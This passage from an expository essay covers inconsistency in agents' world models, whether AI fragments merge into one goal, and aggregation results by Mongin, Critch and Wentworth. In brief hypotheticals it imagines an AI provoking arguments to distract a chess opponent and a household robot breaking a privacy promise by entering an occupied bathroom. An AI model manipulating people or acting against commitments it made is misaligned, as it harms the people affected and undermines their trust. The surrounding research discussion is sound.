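Searching over all joint distributions for the best one quickly becomes difficult, because the number of cases doubles with each new yes-or-no variable. Three variables have 8 possible combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. No cleverer method can always avoid this growth unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This is because a dependency graph can represent any list of logical conditions, with each condition entered as a certainty. The graph is then consistent exactly when some combination of values meets every condition. Deciding whether such a combination exists is a famously hard problem, which makes computing the conflict NP-hard.

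Richardson and colleagues showed that measuring the conflict is equivalent to *inference*, which means calculating probabilities from a graph. They also gave an algorithm that does both efficiently when the graph is close to a tree, meaning that small overlapping groups of variables, arranged in a tree, can cover the graph. The proven upper limit on the algorithm's running time grows roughly as the fourth power of the size of the graph. But for yes-or-no variables, each extra variable in the largest group multiplies that limit by 16.

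The algorithm can quickly measure the conflict in even a very long loop of pairs, because groups of three variables are enough to cover the loop. The graph may still be inconsistent, since beliefs arranged in a loop may have no joint distribution.

### Resolving conflicts locally

An agent with many interlocking beliefs may be unable to measure its total inconsistency, but it can still work on part of it. Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, describe an algorithm that repeats three steps. It chooses which beliefs to attend to and which to allow to change, measures the conflict among the beliefs it is attending to, and adjusts the changeable ones to reduce it. For small steps, the adjustment is

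$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \chi \odot \nabla_\theta \langle\!\langle \varphi \odot M(\theta) \rangle\!\rangle$$

where $\theta$ contains the adjustable numbers in the graph $M$, the double brackets stand for its inconsistency, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the inconsistency rises fastest. The weights $\varphi$ set how much attention each belief receives, and $\chi$ sets how freely each number can change.

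How the algorithm handles the beliefs about Ann, Bob and Cal depends on its focus. If it attends to only two of the three beliefs at a time, it detects no conflict, because any two are consistent. If it attends to all three but can change only the one about Ann and Cal, it lowers the probability that they differ from 0.9 to 0.2, the highest value that fits the other two beliefs. If it can change all three equally, each probability falls to two-thirds. Samiei and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow focus misses some conflicts, and that repairing one may create another elsewhere. For example, the new belief about Ann and Cal might contradict something the agent believes about their work schedules.

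Several standard machine learning methods are special cases of reducing conflict in the graph. Suppose an image classifier gives the correct label a probability of 25 per cent. If the graph contains the image, the label and the classifier, the conflict is $-\log_2 0.25$, or 2 bits. Changing the classifier's weights to reduce this conflict is ordinary training. Changing the label to match the classifier's output is inference. Changing the image until the classifier gives the desired label produces an adversarial example, an input altered to make a network misclassify it.

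An agent can choose actions in the same way. Samiei and colleagues add an optimistic belief to the graph, which conflicts more strongly with worse outcomes. If the agent has complete confidence in its beliefs about the world and only limited confidence in the optimistic belief, the action that leaves the least conflict is the one with the highest expected utility. If these confidence levels are reversed, the agent chooses the action with the best possible result, however unlikely that result is.

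The agent could also reduce the conflict by changing its preferences to suit its situation, or by persuading itself that the world is better than it is. To rule out wishful thinking, the algorithm has to keep beliefs about the world fixed while the agent chooses an action. The general algorithm doesn't determine what to attend to or change, so its users have to supply a procedure for that.

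## Whether fragments merge, and what they want together

An agent may be able to reduce conflict among its beliefs without having any tendency to do so. If training and reflection tend to join fragments, theorems that assume a single model could describe future agents well even if they describe present ones badly. If training and reflection don't tend to join them, it is unclear what goal, if any, an agent with several models has.

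### Reasons to expect one model

The AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis argues in detail that capable agents will have unified world models. *Convergence Towards World-Models* (2022) considers a system that receives rewards but does not initially know what produces them. It can find out only by learning how things in its environment affect one another, so selection favours systems that learn as many of these connections as they can. If the reward depends on something several steps removed from the system's actions, the best action also depends on whatever might interfere along the way.

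In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that an AI's separate pieces of knowledge will end up in one place. An AI that plays chess against people and also debates with them could use two separate models if the activities never overlapped. But if it debates its opponent during the game, a heated exchange may distract the opponent, and the opponent's moves may reveal how they think. An AI that combines the two models makes better predictions and can use both in one plan, for example by starting an argument to win the game. Nobody can tell in advance which facts a plan will need, so the planner needs access to all of them.

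Sharing also saves memory, because one planning algorithm for the whole agent takes less space than a separate one for each skill. Contradictions can also lose money, as when the commuter's two bets on the weather guaranteed a loss. Training that rewarded profit would discourage such contradictions.

The argument from memory is weaker than it looks, because it supports reusing pieces but not necessarily recording how they are linked. Small transformers also tend to factor their world early in training. Experiments on networks that learn about cities give some support to each side. Networks trained on different tasks form differently shaped representations of the same cities, while training on several tasks at once makes the representations more alike. But when researchers later add new cities, training on some of the tasks makes the network worse at fitting them in with the rest.

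Ruthenis accepts that the evidence from language models is mixed. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but did not mention it when talking about the city. Ruthenis suspects that current models are more unified than anyone has yet shown, and that full unity becomes useful only once a system has a general-purpose planner. The claim about planners is hard to test on systems that lack one. The editing result is weak evidence against convergence, because the researchers changed the network's weights directly. A model that learned about the move from ordinary text might have updated both kinds of answer.

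### Reasons to expect several

The AI researcher Richard Ngo expects capable agents to remain coalitions of parts that use different concepts. Ngo argues that forcing the parts into one framework takes a lot of effort and usually loses something, much as a merged political party neglects some of what its founding factions cared about. One part of an agent might have good reason to expect a clever plan to fail but be unable to explain why in the plan's terms. Ngo also thinks useful models are often only partly true. If so, a contradiction between two models is not enough reason to discard either, just as physicists still use both quantum theory and relativity.

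Checking for contradictions is expensive too. An agent with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs to compare, and even that would miss conflicts that appear only among three or more. Suppose that reconciling two fragments costs $c$, that they come into contact with probability $f$, and that the contradiction then costs $L$. Reconciling them pays only if

$$fL > c$$

Whether an agent's fragments merge may depend largely on how often its tasks overlap. Lewis could keep his two maps of Princeton because he rarely needed both at once. For Ruthenis's chess player, who argues with opponents, the overlap is much more frequent, so the two examples are compatible.

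Ngo agrees that coalitions and ideal agents such as AIXI become alike in the limit of perfect planning, but puts that limit well beyond what most people would call superintelligence. One critic replies that heavy optimisation would turn the parts into components of a single agent long before then. The critic cites the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms that looks and behaves like one jellyfish. The critic also allows that an agent might keep several incompatible models, as long as they don't compete for control. The dispute is mainly about whether the parts have goals of their own, and neither position requires a single consistent model of the world.

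*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), by the pseudonymous DragonGod, questions whether intelligent systems will come to maximise one fixed utility function. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals' ancestors reproduce, but mammals now seem to value them for their own sake, and each influences behaviour mainly in certain contexts. DragonGod suspects that learning produces such values in AI systems too, but calls the argument low-confidence speculation. A commenter suggests that agents will resolve conflicts among the things they care about most but won't become utility maximisers in general. Becoming one would mean changing themselves in ways their present values oppose. Another commenter replies that such agents could still build a successor with a fixed goal.

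### Which way to become coherent

Even an agent that notices a contradiction may have no reason to resolve it one way rather than another. Katja Grace, who also works on AI risk, imagines someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This person could trade $2 for an apple, then the apple for $1. The usual conclusion is that they have lost a dollar and should change their preferences. But those preferences also imply that $1 is as good as $2, so by their own standards they have lost nothing. Grace argues that such a person could justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Yet people seem to become more coherent over time, and Grace asks for an explanation that would also apply to AI.

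When fragments hold conflicting beliefs, the facts can determine how to resolve the conflict. If it rains on 70 per cent of days, bets based on the commuter's 40 per cent credence at home will lose money, and correcting that credence also removes the contradiction. In Elga and Rayo's theory, a train of thought can likewise make every fragment agree on a question of logic. But a commuter who minds getting wet more at work than at home can't learn from observation which attitude to keep. Training could settle the matter by rewarding one of them, but then the reward would determine which attitude remained, and different training would have produced a different agent.

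### A gamble that both fragments prefer

Suppose an agent has two fragments that differ in both beliefs and values, and merges them into one credence function and one utility function. A modest requirement is that if both fragments prefer one option to another, the merged agent should too. Economists call this the *Pareto principle* and usually apply it to a planner who combines different people's preferences.

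Let fragment A value outcome $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0, while fragment B values $x$ at 0 and $y$ at 1. A gives event $E$ a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.1. The agent can choose between a gamble that yields $x$ if $E$ happens and $y$ if it doesn't, and a sure outcome $z$ that each fragment values at 0.6.

| | Fragment A | Fragment B | Merged agent, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of $x$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
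| Utility of $y$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of $E$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | Any |
| Expected utility of the gamble | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Utility of $z$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both fragments prefer the gamble, because each expects to get its favourite outcome. The merged agent values $x$ and $y$ equally, so the gamble is worth 0.5 to it whatever probability it assigns to $E$, and it chooses $z$.

Unequal weights can fix this choice, but in other cases they will make the merged agent choose an option that both fragments like less. If A's utilities get a weight of 0.8 and B's get 0.2, and the merged agent adopts A's probability of 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.74 and the agent takes it. Now suppose the agent can have either $z$ if $E$ doesn't happen or $y$ if $E$ happens, and gets nothing otherwise. Both fragments value getting nothing at 0. A values the first option at 0.06 and the second at 0, and B values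 them at 0.54 and 0.1, so both prefer the first. The merged agent picks the second, because it values the first at 0.06 and the second at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

### Mongin's theorem

No choice of weights and probabilities avoids the problem unless one fragment takes over completely. The economist Philippe Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a general result of this kind for agents that satisfy Savage's axioms. A later paper, Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a version for two parties with simple conditions:

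- Both parties and the merged agent maximise expected utility, and the value of an outcome does not depend on which state occurs.
- The outcomes include lotteries, and there are finitely many states.
- The parties have different probabilities.
- Neither party's utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's.

Under these conditions, if the merged agent strictly prefers whatever both parties strictly prefer, it must have exactly the beliefs and preferences of one of them. A stronger Pareto principle also requires it to prefer an option that one party prefers and the other finds equally good. No merged agent can satisfy this principle, because an agent with one party's preferences is indifferent whenever that party is, even if the other party has a preference.

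To see why, note that the Pareto principle forces the merged agent's expected utility to be a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, apart from a constant. With weights $a$ and $b$, the value of an act $f$ is

$$V(f) = \sum_s \left[a\,P_A(s)\,u_A(f(s)) + b\,P_B(s)\,u_B(f(s))\right]$$

For the merged agent to have one utility function over outcomes, the balance between $aP_A(s)$ and $bP_B(s)$ must be the same in every state. With equal weights, the balance is 9 to 1 in A's favour if $E$ happens and 9 to 1 in B's favour if it doesn't. The balance can be constant only if the parties have the same probabilities or one of them has no weight. With more than two parties, Mongin needs stronger conditions to conclude that one party dictates both beliefs and values. No party's probabilities can be a weighted combination of the others' probabilities, and no party's utilities can be a weighted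 combination of the others' utilities.

If the merged agent's utilities can depend on the state, the weighted sum satisfies every version of the Pareto principle. In the example, $x$ would be worth nine times as much as $y$ if $E$ happened, and a ninth as much if it didn't. But then the agent's choices no longer reveal its beliefs, because the same choices fit a probability of one half for $E$ and also fit other probabilities if the utilities are adjusted to match.

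Even slight differences in belief can rule out a merger. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) considers agents who are unsure which probabilities are right but find some more plausible than others. Suppose each agent cares about some choice that leaves the others indifferent. Then a planner who follows the Pareto principle must ignore at least one agent, unless there is a probability distribution that all of them consider among the most plausible.

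An approximate merger is easier when the parties have similar values. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) studies Pareto conditions that hold only roughly. If two parties' utilities never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the average of their expected utilities is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the expected utility for a single agent with one party's utilities and the average of their beliefs. In the example, the utilities differ by as much as 1, so the error could be as large as 0.5.

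### Agreement for opposite reasons

The merged agent may be right to refuse the gamble. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two people who agree to fight a duel because each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. They can't both be right, so it is hard to see why their agreement should lead society to prefer the duel. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), Mongin argues that the Pareto principle is too broad because it covers such cases. Fragments A and B are in a similar position. A prefers the gamble only if the probability of $E$ is above 0.6, and B only if it is below 0.4, so no single probability would lead both to prefer it.

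Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto principle only to choices that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. A merged agent can then average the parties' utilities and, separately, their beliefs. A and B can merge this way, but each has to give up a gamble it thinks is good.

Mongin's theorem is an obstacle to merging only if the fragments have to consent, as negotiating people would. Gradient descent does not require their consent. It changes weights according to the training objective, and could produce a unified agent that both fragments would have rejected.

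### Weights that follow the evidence

In 2017, the AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what a single policy must do to serve two parties efficiently when each judges it by its own beliefs. A policy is efficient in this sense if no other policy would look better to one party without looking worse to the other. Critch showed that such a policy acts as if it chose each action $a$ to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{observations so far})\;\mathbb{E}_i[U_i \mid \text{history}, a]$$

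where $w_i$ is party $i$'s initial weight and $P_i$ is the probability that its beliefs gave to what the agent has observed, given the agent's actions. A party's influence grows when it predicts events better than the other party does.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the agent can wait to see whether $E$ happens before choosing $x$, $y$ or $z$. If $E$ happens, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. Outcome $x$ then scores 0.45 and $z$ scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent chooses $x$. If $E$ doesn't happen, the agent chooses $y$ by the same calculation. This policy reproduces the gamble both fragments preferred, whereas an agent with fixed equal weights would choose $z$ either way. If two independent events happened that A had thought were each 90 per cent likely and B had thought were each 10 per cent likely, A's weight would be 81 times B's.

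This doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, because the policy does not maximise one fixed utility function over outcomes. It behaves like an agent that is unsure whether it is in A's world, where A's values apply, or in B's world, where B's values apply. As it learns about the world, it changes what it pursues. If the parties have the same beliefs, their predictions are equally good, so the weights never change.

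Critch's result describes efficient policies but does not show that learning produces them. It also requires commitment, because B would do better by abandoning the arrangement once $E$ has happened. A system whose fragments could renegotiate might therefore not keep to it.

### Subagents that must agree

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) models an agent as a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. For example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. Both accept a swap from plain cheese to either topping, but one of them vetoes any swap between the two toppings. The committee keeps whichever topping it has, so nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. This doesn't establish that the agent has separate parts, since a single mechanism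 could produce the same choices.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth changed position after the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that the members would gain by making a contract. Suppose that two people rate pizzas as follows:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each sometimes waives his veto, with probabilities that keep the total amount of anchovy the same, some mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni ones. If this happens one evening in ten, each gains an average of 0.1 units of utility per evening. Wentworth concludes that committees will tend to make such deals until they act like a single utility maximiser. The researcher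 Sami Petersen replies that an agent with incomplete preferences need not want to make the commitment that two separate negotiators would.

The argument assumes that both members expect the same trades to be offered. Wentworth acknowledges that if their beliefs differ, there may be no set of probabilities that suits both, and suggests that bets between them might restore the deal. But Critch's result indicates that an efficient deal with bets would give them a policy whose priorities changed as events favoured one member's beliefs, rather than one with a fixed utility function over pizzas.

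### Ascribing a goal to the whole

If an agent's fragments share a utility function and differ only in their beliefs, the agent has one goal, even though its choices may look inconsistent. If their values differ too, a claim about "the agent's goal" needs to specify a context or a set of weights. If those weights change over time, as Critch's do, the claim could also go out of date. A researcher who measured the agent's priorities before $E$ would find A and B balanced, and would badly mispredict what the agent did afterwards.

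Ruthenis replies that this is probably temporary. *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes several ways an agent's separate habits could develop. They might share one planner but take turns controlling it, which would leave the agent inconsistent. The agent might instead work out and pursue a weighted average of their aims, or the habit with the best planner might take over. If the agent readily replaced old habits with better ones, it might end up pursuing the reward itself. Ruthenis adds that an early habit could last if it pursues a good substitute for the real source of reward, because it may become so dominant that a more accurate habit learned later never displaces it.

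DragonGod thinks there may never be a single goal to find, and that a list of what influences the agent in each context would predict its behaviour better. Egan's warning about adding fragments too freely also applies to such a list, so a fair test of either view would be to predict choices in untested situations where two contexts overlap.

### Goals that only one fragment can represent

A merged utility function needs a value from each fragment for every outcome, but a fragment may lack the concepts to distinguish some outcomes. For example, a household robot might use one model for conversation, which represents privacy, and another for navigation, which represents only walls, doors and obstacles. The robot might sincerely promise not to disturb anyone in the bathroom, then drive in because that is the shortest route. Giving privacy a higher utility wouldn't help, because the navigation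 model describes the route the same way whether or not anyone is in there.

Ruthenis would expect a capable robot to outgrow this, because a planner that can use any concept will do better than one that can't. Ngo's picture suggests that the conversational part could instead veto a route without translating its objection into walls and doors. But a veto works only if that part learns about the route in time and understands where it leads. Both solutions require the fragments to communicate, though a veto requires much less communication than a shared model.

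### Reading beliefs and goals from one place

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes that researchers decode an AI's whole world model at once. They could then see what the AI knows and use its own concepts to give it a better goal, such as obedience to its operators. Ruthenis thinks this is feasible because many parts of the AI have to use the same information, which should push the world model towards a consistent format. If researchers worked out that format, they would not have to interpret each concept separately.

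If the model is fragmented, researchers could decode one part correctly and still be wrong about what the AI will do. For example, they might find an accurate belief about rain in the fragment that guides conversation, while another fragment decides whether to pack an umbrella. A commenter on Ruthenis's proposal raises a similar problem for goals. An AI may contain several concepts that roughly match a human one, and weight them differently. Researchers who attached a goal to one version of "obedience" would not know whether the others still influenced the AI's choices. To find out, they would have to change the concept in one context and check whether behaviour changed in others.

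A common format would make this work easier even if the contents were scattered or contradictory, since the same method could read every fragment, but it would not show which fragment was in control. Ruthenis's later *Research Agenda* (2025) relies less on what ordinary training produces and proposes building a world model that people can interpret, without an agent attached. Ruthenis is cautiously optimistic that this is possible, but warns that the process that builds such a powerful model might itself develop dangerous goals.
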